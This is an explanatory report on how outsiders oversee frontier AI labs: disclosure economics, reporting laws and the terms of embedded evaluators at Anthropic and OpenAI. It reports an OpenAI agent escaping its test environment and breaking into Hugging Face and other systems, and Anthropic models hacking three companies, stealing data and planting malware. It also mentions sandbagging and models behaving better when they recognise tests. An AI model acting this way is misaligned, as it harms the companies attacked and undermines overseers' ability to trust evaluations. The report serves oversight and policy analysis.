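# Independent oversight of frontier AI labs when the labs hold the evidence

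## What frontier AI labs know and who is meant to check them

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Independent oversight means that people outside a lab's management, such as legislators, judges, technical experts, auditors and journalists, try to find out what the lab does and hold it to account. This is difficult mainly because the lab owns the models and keeps the records, so overseers usually have to learn about a risk from the company that created it.

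A frontier AI lab knows facts relevant to risk that an overseer does not know and cannot easily check, which researchers call an information asymmetry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests. Much of this information stays inside the company.

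*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) treats AI governance as partly an information problem. It argues that reliable information is close to necessary for making an industry safe, but not sufficient, and that the industry cannot be the only source of it. Its cautionary example is the tobacco industry, which for about fifty years concealed data showing that its products caused harm.

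Some of the evidence that labs hold has to stay out of public view, so the practical problem is deciding who else gets to see it. Labs already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to build a biological or chemical weapon, and few people would want them to stop. Other material is commercially valuable or private to customers.

### The evidence a lab holds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of labs, gives the fullest list of evidence an auditor might want. Several of its many contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have a stake in the idea. The paper lists more than thirty sources, from a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to casual conversations with employees. The private material falls into roughly eight groups, and an outsider would learn little about most of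 them without the lab's help.

| Evidence | What it includes | Could an outsider reconstruct it without the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Research prototypes, earlier versions, copies without safeguards | No. Outsiders may not know that the model exists |
| Training data and methods | Datasets, model design, training procedure, records of computing power | In fragments, by studying what a released model produces |
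| Internal test results | Scores, test questions, scoring rules, raw outputs, including the bad results | Partly, by running fresh tests on the released product |
| Agents' logs | Step-by-step records of what AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) did | Rarely. A company that an agent breaks into has only its own side of the record |
| Incident records | Reports of failures, near misses and misuse | Only where the trouble reached someone outside who noticed |
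| Security records | Who can reach the models, known weaknesses, past break-ins | No. A theft may never come to light |
| Staff opinions | Doubts, dissent, internal critiques | Only if staff talk |
| Release decisions | Minutes, approval emails, the arguments for going ahead | The outcome is public, but the reasons usually are not |

Unreleased models are the hardest to oversee. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that labs increasingly use their own highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. Regulators can at least look at a product on sale, but when only employees use a model, regulators cannot establish for themselves that it exists, what it can do or how the lab uses it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the circular legal problem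 that results. Whether a law covers a company can depend on how much computing power went into a model, or on what the model can do. Those facts are in the company's files, which the regulator may have no power to demand until it has shown that the law applies.

Testing a released model is an imperfect substitute for seeing a lab's internal test results, although anyone can buy access and do it. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, according to Brundage and colleagues. They were therefore testing a model behind its safeguards, which can hide what it would do if those safeguards failed. The product also includes filters, hidden instructions and access to tools, which all change the model's behaviour and which the lab can alter the week after a test. Labs run many variants at once, so a clean result on the flagship chatbot may not hold for an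 internal tool with wider permissions. A capable model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which is known as sandbagging.

Outsiders sometimes discover incidents involving AI labs, but they may not know who caused them. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed test environment and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, before it knew whose agent was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agent was its own.

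Labs rarely disclose even that much about their security records. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and Brundage and colleagues think there are probably many more undisclosed cases.

Staff opinions can show an overseer where an argument is weak. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. Anthropic had given METR interviews with key employees and written answers to questions. It had also shared an internal team's draft critique of the report, which METR could not have found by testing a public chatbot.

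### Hidden facts and hidden conduct

An overseer may not know whether an AI lab's new model can write a working cyberattack, which is a hidden fact about the model. It also may not know whether the lab followed its safety framework, which is hidden conduct. A safety framework is the published document that sets out which severe risks the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

Checking a model and checking a lab's conduct require different evidence. Testing the model harder won't reveal hidden conduct, because a model can pass every outside test even if the lab skipped its own. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few weeks of testing, with a little inside information, could support a statement such as "we found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks". Such a check would miss gaps between the lab's paperwork and its practice. To confirm that a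 lab followed its release procedure, they think an auditor would need months, a good deal of internal documentation and interviews with staff across departments. Even then, the auditor would be assuming that nobody at the lab was actively deceiving them.

A lab usually knows more about its own conduct than about its models' flaws. A model might do so many different things that developers will miss important flaws even if they try hard to find them, and Anderljung and colleagues add that a developer may have reasons not to try very hard. So a perfectly candid lab could still mislead the public about what its model can do. But somebody inside nearly always knows what the lab has done, which is one reason employees matter so much to oversight.

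A company's conduct can also keep a test from measuring what it otherwise could. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them, so the tests didn't show how much the cars polluted on the road.

### Five layers of oversight

Five kinds of overseer, or layers, are supposed to deal with all this.

- Legislatures see the reports that their laws oblige labs to file, and whatever witnesses tell a hearing. They can demand documents and testimony by subpoena, a legally binding order, and they can pass laws that impose duties and fines on every lab at once.
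- Courts see what the parties to a lawsuit put before them, including internal papers and sworn answers that a lab must hand over in discovery, the evidence-gathering stage of a case. Judges can award damages or order a lab to stop doing something, but only after somebody has brought a case.
- Expert inspectors, from government institutes or nonprofits, see the models themselves and occasionally the lab's internal tools and staff. For the most part they can demand only what the lab has agreed to give, and the worst they can usually impose is a critical report.
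- Auditors see the records and systems that bear on a particular claim or standard, such as the lab's own safety framework. They can ask for whatever the terms of the audit allow and can refuse to give a clean opinion, which hurts the lab only if a law, a customer or an insurer requires one.
- The press and insiders see what employees, leaked documents and injured parties bring to light. They can compel nobody to answer and can impose only publicity, though publicity may set the other overseers moving.

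Overseers need to be able to interpret the evidence they receive, and the labs have the advantage here too. Hatheway (2026) notes in an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. External evaluators often receive limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice.

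### The five parts of independence

Labs and their critics both say that outside checks should be independent, and they can mean quite different things by it. Anderljung and colleagues break the idea down into decisions over which a lab has to give up some control. They treat payment and selection together. With those two separated, independence has five parts:

- Money: who pays the overseer, and would a harsh finding cost it income?
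- Appointment: who picks the overseer, and who can replace it?
- Access: who decides what the overseer may see?
- Conclusions: does the overseer choose its own questions and methods and reach its own verdict?
- Publication: can the overseer tell anyone what it found without the lab's permission?

An overseer can have some of these without the others. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that labs have provided access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish. However, Anthropic invited METR in, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.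 Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's four requirements for an outside evaluator as expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, with no separate requirement about who chooses the evaluator.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, does not depend on fees from the labs it tests. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses it, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards. That is far better access than most evaluators get. But CAISI gets it by voluntary agreement, and Hatheway objects that it describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government, which is an odd role for an independent inspector.

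An overseer's need for access probably does the most to undermine the other parts of its independence. Anderljung and colleagues observe that whoever grants access can in effect veto the oversight. An overseer with its own funding and full freedom to publish may still go easy on a lab because it wants access again next year. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about auditors' fees. A rule that payment must not depend on the result is not enough if the auditor suspects that future work or continued access depends on it.

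### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, US labs' binding reporting duties come mainly from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The federal government has mostly relied on cooperation. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe an executive order that asks developers to submit models for voluntary review up to 30 days before release. They also describe an exception to this approach, export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models until the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had decided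 not to publish the framework for vetting models. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outside evaluators still work inside labs largely by invitation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills before Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no consensus yet on what a final law would contain. Democrats take control of both houses in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that incoming committee chairs are already promising to investigate AI companies,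 though the states may still move faster.

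## When a lab reveals what it knows and when it stays silent

A lab that knows more than its overseers has to decide how much to tell them. Economists have studied a similar decision since the 1980s, mostly using models in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. These models describe real companies only crudely, but they help explain when overseers can infer from a lab's silence that it is hiding bad news, and when they can't.

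### Why silence can give a lab away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the basic argument with a box that may contain up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet but may not lie. A buyer who hears nothing should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller might as well state the true number.

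Suppose that each lab has measured its model's safety on a scale from 0 (terrible) to 1 (excellent), and that every value is equally likely. If all labs kept quiet, overseers would assume the average, 0.5, so any lab with a result above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once those labs publish, the silent ones average 0.25, so labs between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by publishing too. The average for silent labs then drops to 0.125, and the process continues until only a lab with the worst possible result has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

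In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studies a "persuasion game," in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. He proves that the interested party shows everything, because the decision-maker assumes that anything missing is very bad.

Where buyers can check every claim for free, a ban on lying is enough to keep sellers from misleading them by keeping quiet, even if there is only one seller. Grossman points out that people often want laws to force disclosure because they think sellers mislead buyers this way. If AI labs' claims could be checked for free, the law would have little to do beyond banning lies.

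Most of the assumptions do not hold for AI labs. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which an overseer of an AI lab can hardly ever do.

Publishing can also have a cost. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, Smith describes a model in which disclosure has a fixed cost, c. A lab then publishes only if its result beats the overseers' estimate of silent labs' results by at least c. On the 0-to-1 scale, it hides everything below 2c. If publishing would reveal trade secrets worth 0.1 on that scale, the lab hides the worst 20 per cent of results, even though everyone knows that it ran the test. Smith notes that companies often redact contracts that they have to file with the US securities regulator, and that in many such cases outsiders know that the managers have the information.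 An overseer who can read the evidence in confidence lowers the cost of disclosure, which weakens one of the lab's better excuses for withholding results.

### When a lab may have nothing to report

Managers withhold some information that their company could reveal at no cost. Dye's best-known explanation, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), is that outsiders can't be sure the managers have any information. A manager who knows nothing usually can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for uninformed.

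The size of the effect is easy to work out on the same scale. Let p be the chance that a lab holds evidence about its model's safety. A lab with evidence publishes any result above some threshold, t, and hides anything below it. Two kinds of lab are then silent:

- Labs with no evidence make up a share 1 − p of all labs. Their models' average safety is 1/2.
- Labs with bad results make up a share p·t. Their models' average safety is t/2.

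Overseers can't tell these labs apart, so they assign all of them the average:

[(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p·t]

A lab whose result is exactly t should gain nothing either way, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives:

p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

The solution is t = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)). The lab hides the worst 41 per cent of results at p = 0.5 and the worst 24 per cent at p = 0.9.

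| Chance that a lab holds evidence | Results it would hide | Chance that it is silent | Share of silent labs that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Worst 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | Worst 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | Worst 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | Worst 9% | 10% | 90% |

Even if overseers are 99 per cent sure that a lab has evidence, the lab can still hide the worst 9 per cent of results, which are presumably the ones overseers most want to see. When the probability that a lab has evidence rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the share of all labs that conceal something stays at about 21 per cent, because each lab with evidence hides less but more labs have evidence to hide. Overseers can infer more from silence, however. Most silent labs have no evidence at 50 per cent, but most are hiding some at 90 per cent, so overseers rate a silent lab at 0.24 instead of 0.41.

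This penalizes honest labs that have no evidence, because overseers mark them down along with the rest. It also helps the worst labs. If a lab has measured its model's safety at 0.05, overseers treat it as if the figure were 0.24 or 0.41.

Outside news can lead labs to publish some of the results they had withheld. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider what happens when investors learn of bad news independently. Some managers then release information they had withheld, because it shows that things are less bad than investors now fear. Suppose an accident elsewhere convinces overseers that no model is safer than 0.8. With p still at 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.41 to 0.33, so a lab with a result of 0.35 now does better by publishing it, while a lab with a result of 0.1 still stays silent.

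### Duties to test and duties to tell

If labs can hide bad results because overseers don't know whether they tested, an obvious remedy is to require testing. Once the law requires a particular test and overseers know that the lab ran it, p is 1 for that test, and a missing result again looks like a bad one. At first, overseers only need to know that the result exists.

For the same reason, a lab should have to say which tests it ran. Milgrom studies a salesman who has more data than his customer can take in. The salesman shows the best few pieces, and the customer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a lab runs thirty tests and reports ten, a reader should likewise assume that the other twenty results are no better than the worst of the ten. But a reader who doesn't know that there were thirty tests may mistake ten good results for a clean record.

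The wording of a reporting rule affects how much a lab has to reveal. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers report on their most advanced models. In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR backed the idea and asked for the rule to cover results on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication from any red-team testing (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) that a company "has conducted". A lab that had conducted none would have had nothing to report. METR also suggested specific tests the bureau could ask about, such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous biological knowledge, and Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. Naming tests is the better protection because a missing Cybench result is easy to notice,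 whereas a general request for "relevant results" lets the lab decide which results are relevant.

A duty to disclose risks can discourage firms from looking for them if there is no duty to test. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) accept that mandatory disclosure is better for consumers once a firm has the information. But they find that firms gather more information about risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold anything unfavourable.

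The 0-to-1 example shows why. With p at 0.5 and disclosure voluntary, overseers rate an untested, silent lab at 0.41. A lab that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so its rating averages 0.59, and testing raises its rating by 0.17 on average. Now suppose the law makes labs publish every result, and they all obey. Overseers then know that a silent lab did not test, so they rate it at the plain average, 0.5. A lab that tests can also expect 0.5 on average, so it gains nothing by paying for the test.

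Economists disagree about how much this should worry a legislator. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. Part of the issue is whether information lets someone do something useful or only tells them early what they would have learned anyway. In the toy example, the lab's gain of 0.17 comes entirely from looking better, and no model becomes safer. But Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, find that if owners already know more than buyers before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the ideal outcome, and voluntary disclosure can sometimes do better. A frontier lab seems closer to this case, because its engineers usually have some idea which tests will go badly.

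Still, labs have good reasons to test, because they want their products to work and can't fix faults they haven't found. The discouragement probably matters most for tests that the lab doesn't need commercially and that could produce only unwelcome news, such as checking whether a model is deceiving its developers. Those tests should be made compulsory first. Overseers also need some say in how the lab runs them, or it can comply with a test too weak to find anything.

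### Claims that nobody can check

The discussion so far has assumed that anything a lab says is true, because somebody could check it. Much of what companies say about safety is harder to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A patient can't verify this, partly because nobody has defined "best". A lab's statement that it takes safety seriously has the same problem.

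Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that nobody can check and that carry no direct penalty or reward. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that such claims can carry some information, but only if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. In a safety version of their standard example, a lab knows its true score and wants overseers to believe a figure 0.1 higher. Exact scores are useless, because every lab would inflate them. The lab can credibly send at most two messages, "poor" for scores below 0.3 and "good" for those above. Overseers take "poor" to mean 0.15 and "good" to mean 0.65. A lab at exactly 0.3 wants them to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference. A lab clearly below 0.3 prefers "poor", because "good" would leave overseers further from the figure it wants them to believe.

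If the lab wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, overseers learn nothing. They also learn nothing from a lab that wants to look as safe as possible whatever the truth, because it would always say "good".

Precise wording doesn't make a claim credible if the listener can't see the evidence. "The model failed 97 per cent of our bioweapons tasks" sounds much more solid than "the model is safe", and an inspector with the model and the test questions could check it. But a reader outside the company can't verify either statement, so both are cheap talk. Smith mentions that an auditor's certification or the threat of a lawsuit over a false statement can make a disclosed fact believable.

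Grossman offers another solution, a guarantee. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car was built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. A seller who knows the car is good can promise to pay if it does, and buyers should be suspicious of a seller who promises less than full cover. For a lab, the nearest equivalent is accepting liability for the harm its models cause. In an earlier version of their paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) conclude that voluntary and mandatory disclosure have the same result under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm even if it took every care. The firm gains nothing by hiding a risk because it will have to pay for the harm anyway. This depends on victims being able to trace the harm to the lab and on the lab being able to pay, and neither is certain in the kind of disaster that worries people most.

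### When concealment pays

Suppose now that a lab does have a duty to disclose, and is considering whether to break it. Leaving conscience aside, concealment pays unless:

(chance of a check) × (chance that the check detects it) × (penalty) > gain from concealment

If there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone checks, and a check has a 50 per cent chance of finding the hidden result, the lab has a 5 per cent chance of getting caught. If concealment is worth $50 million, perhaps because it avoids a delayed launch, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to deter the lab.

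Few legislatures will impose fines of that size for a missing report. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. If a lab has a 5 per cent chance of getting caught, even the maximum fine outweighs the gain from concealment only when that gain is below $50,000. A fixed fine is also least likely to deter the most serious concealment, because the lab with the most alarming result usually has the most to gain from hiding it.

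Better checking is a more practical way to make concealment unprofitable. If the chance of a check rises to 50 per cent and the chance of detection to 80 per cent, a penalty of just over $125 million is enough. At present the chance of a serious check may be well below 10 per cent. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Common Dreams reported two experts' complaint that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. The chance of detection also depends on who does the checking. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that a checker who relies on the lab for income may not look very hard.

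Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, derives a similar condition from a formal model. A seller who hides bad news overcharges the buyer, and if an investigator finds out, the seller owes damages equal to some multiple of the overcharge. Hiding the news is profitable as long as the chance of getting caught times that multiple is below 1. If the chance is 5 per cent, the multiple has to be above 20 to make hiding unprofitable, which is the same ratio as $1 billion to $50 million.

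In Dye's model, a moderate penalty may fail to increase disclosure, and can even reduce it. When damages are proportional to the gain, a multiple of 19 doesn't make the seller any more willing to disclose at a given price, because hiding is still profitable on average. Raising damages can reduce disclosure because the money goes to buyers. They will pay more for a product whose seller has kept quiet if they may be compensated later, which makes silence more profitable. The published version, Dye (2017), reports that a higher chance of getting caught can have the same effect. Fines that go to the state should avoid this particular problem, since customers don't expect to receive the money, but the fines still have to be large enough to make hiding unprofitable.

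### Reputation, conscience and ignorance

Smith cites research by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), who found that companies issue unfavorable forecasts more often than standard models of voluntary disclosure predict. The models assume that managers care only about today's share price, but managers may also want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit if they withhold bad news for too long. Grossman deliberately left out reputation, by assuming that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, to make the case for silence as strong as possible. A frontier lab deals with the same governments and large customers year after year, so it has more to lose from being caught, though its reputation won't suffer if the secret never comes out.

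The models also treat a company as a single decision-maker. In a lab, a bad test result may pass through dozens of people, any of whom may decide that hiding it is wrong. If twenty employees know about it and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. The true figure could be far lower, because employees share managers, lawyers and worries about their careers, so their decisions aren't independent. Even so, a leak may well be more likely than an official inspection.

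Incidents that a lab never noticed are harder to deal with, because the lab can neither disclose nor conceal them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face and found that, months earlier, a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. Anthropic's models had then hacked three other companies, stealing data in one case and planting malware in another, and nobody had noticed at the time.

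Anthropic then disclosed what it had found. This may have been candour, but it also fits Jung and Kwon's account, since OpenAI's news had just given everyone reason to think worse of a lab that stayed silent. An outsider could not easily tell whether a company had just discovered an incident or had known for months and chosen that moment to disclose it. According to Fortune, Anthropic had not known. If so, a billion-dollar penalty for concealment would have made no difference, because somebody would first have had to read the logs at the time.

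## Expert inspection inside the labs

Expert inspectors are the overseers best able to interpret an AI lab's logs, but until recently they rarely saw any. They usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deception and wants to do more of its work inside labs, so it stands to gain from this argument.

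The argument for expert inspection is still a good one. Some of the gravest risks come from models that a lab uses internally, long before anyone outside can buy them. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model. Evaluation awareness is also a problem, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts who work on a lab's premises or systems with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit some. The labs have largely set the terms that determine what these evaluators can learn and disclose.

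### Who chooses the inspector and the question

In the United States, labs choose their own inspectors. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 commits them to independent evaluation but, according to Reuters, does not specify how to conduct the reviews. Anthropic chose METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

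An inspector chosen by the lab may still be independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. METR accepts no fee, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It could therefore pay its staff even if every lab cut off contact, though it would have much less to inspect.

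Goodfire, which studies what goes on inside models, is a harder case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. This work may be valuable, but it looks more like consulting than inspection.

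Labs also influence which questions inspectors ask. METR proposed a broad survey at OpenAI of misalignment, meaning model behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions, and wanted to study internal incidents. OpenAI agreed to a narrower study. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had wanted a wider scope, and the two are still negotiating a further study of OpenAI's monitoring.

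Apollo Research will examine four claims at OpenAI, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. This follows the approach in Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them. The approach makes it harder for the developer to be vague, because it has to write down claims that could turn out to be false. But an evaluator who works through a list of claims may never examine a subject the lab left off the list. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices.

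### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It is also encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

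Reuters lists three things that remain off limits: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the model's design). Anthropic has an obvious reason for each exclusion, but each could hide something important. Customer data would help METR see what agents do on other people's computers. Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers, who are likely to be in many of the important conversations after a serious incident. Architecture can affect whether a model reasons in readable text, which much of the monitoring of AI agents depends on.

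Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, and METR can publicly dispute any redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. METR could write, for instance, that Anthropic had removed the main evidence for a finding and that METR saw no good reason for the removal. Readers would then know what to question the company about, even without seeing the evidence. METR has also told Reuters that its report will describe the limitations of its work, including those on scope and access.

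Few evaluators will get terms as good as these. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Narrow investigations: evaluators study a limited question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio works on these terms.
- Wider information: evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- Employee-like access: evaluators work much as staff do and have similar publication rights to those in the middle tier. In October METR was the only one.

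SecureBio published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic says that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. There are sensible reasons to limit an organisation that has never handled a lab's secrets, but an evaluator has a reason to be agreeable when the company it is evaluating decides whether to relax those limits.

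Anthropic justifies the programme by arguing that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators in confidence and lets them publish evidence and conclusions. The public benefits only if the evaluators can say something useful afterwards.

### The negotiations over publication

The labs began the autumn's negotiations by offering evaluators less freedom than this. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have shifted its position in talks with some evaluators, and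 it announced the METR deal a week later.

The companies worried that embedded staff might carry trade secrets to a rival. According to one of Reuters' sources, the negotiators discussed having lab employees observe the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both measures would weaken oversight. Employees are unlikely to voice doubts to an evaluator with a colleague watching, and there are too few skilled evaluators for each lab to have its own.

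The worry about leaks is reasonable, since an evaluator with access to several labs would be an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and, in a separate incident, probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Both companies disputed parts of the Reuters account. Anthropic said that "seeking significant control" did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But Anthropic's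 reply leaves open the possibility that the description is accurate for some of its discussions, and a company that can remove the evidence from a report doesn't need to approve the full text.

Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Technology companies commonly use such clauses, but at AI labs, unlike in most industries, the confidential information is also the best evidence of whether the product is dangerous.

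On 14 October the evaluator METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked in a public letter for independent control of findings, broad access to labs and protection from retaliation. A lab can retaliate simply by no longer inviting an evaluator. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access.

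The terms that OpenAI agreed with Apollo in November partly meet these demands. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

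One of OpenAI's conditions is that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule would protect the company from an employee's honest mistake. It also lets management decide whether to confirm what staff have told an inspector, even though those conversations may be the only evidence that somebody skipped a safety test.

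Three former OpenAI safety researchers object to the arrangement. One, Mikita Balesni, describes outside auditors haggling over small improvements to their access after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access. thezvi is glad the work is happening and thinks the partners are good, but agrees that the arrangement falls well short of the promise. The evaluators have no access to Slack, the internal messaging system, and can talk to only some of the staff. Transluce, which has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests, can't share results about internal models publicly.

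### Reviewing a report that the lab wrote

For its risk reports, Anthropic gave METR a more modest role than embedding. Anthropic wrote a document arguing that the risk from its models was low, and METR assessed the argument using some private evidence. Anthropic could revise the document in response to METR's questions. According to METR (2025), both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions during the October 2025 review. METR concluded that the redactions in the public report were justified on balance and accurately marked.

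METR has also published reviews critical of Anthropic. In May 2026 it examined Anthropic's claims about automated research and development, which is the use of AI to build better AI. METR (2026) concluded that this part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and how the questions were framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people give badly calibrated answers to such surveys.

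METR's private access gave its criticism more weight. It had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic therefore couldn't easily reply that the convincing evidence was in material METR hadn't read.

Six months later, METR and Anthropic had a subtler disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk. Such thresholds are a large part of the purpose of a safety framework, and a lab has an obvious interest in deciding that it hasn't reached one.

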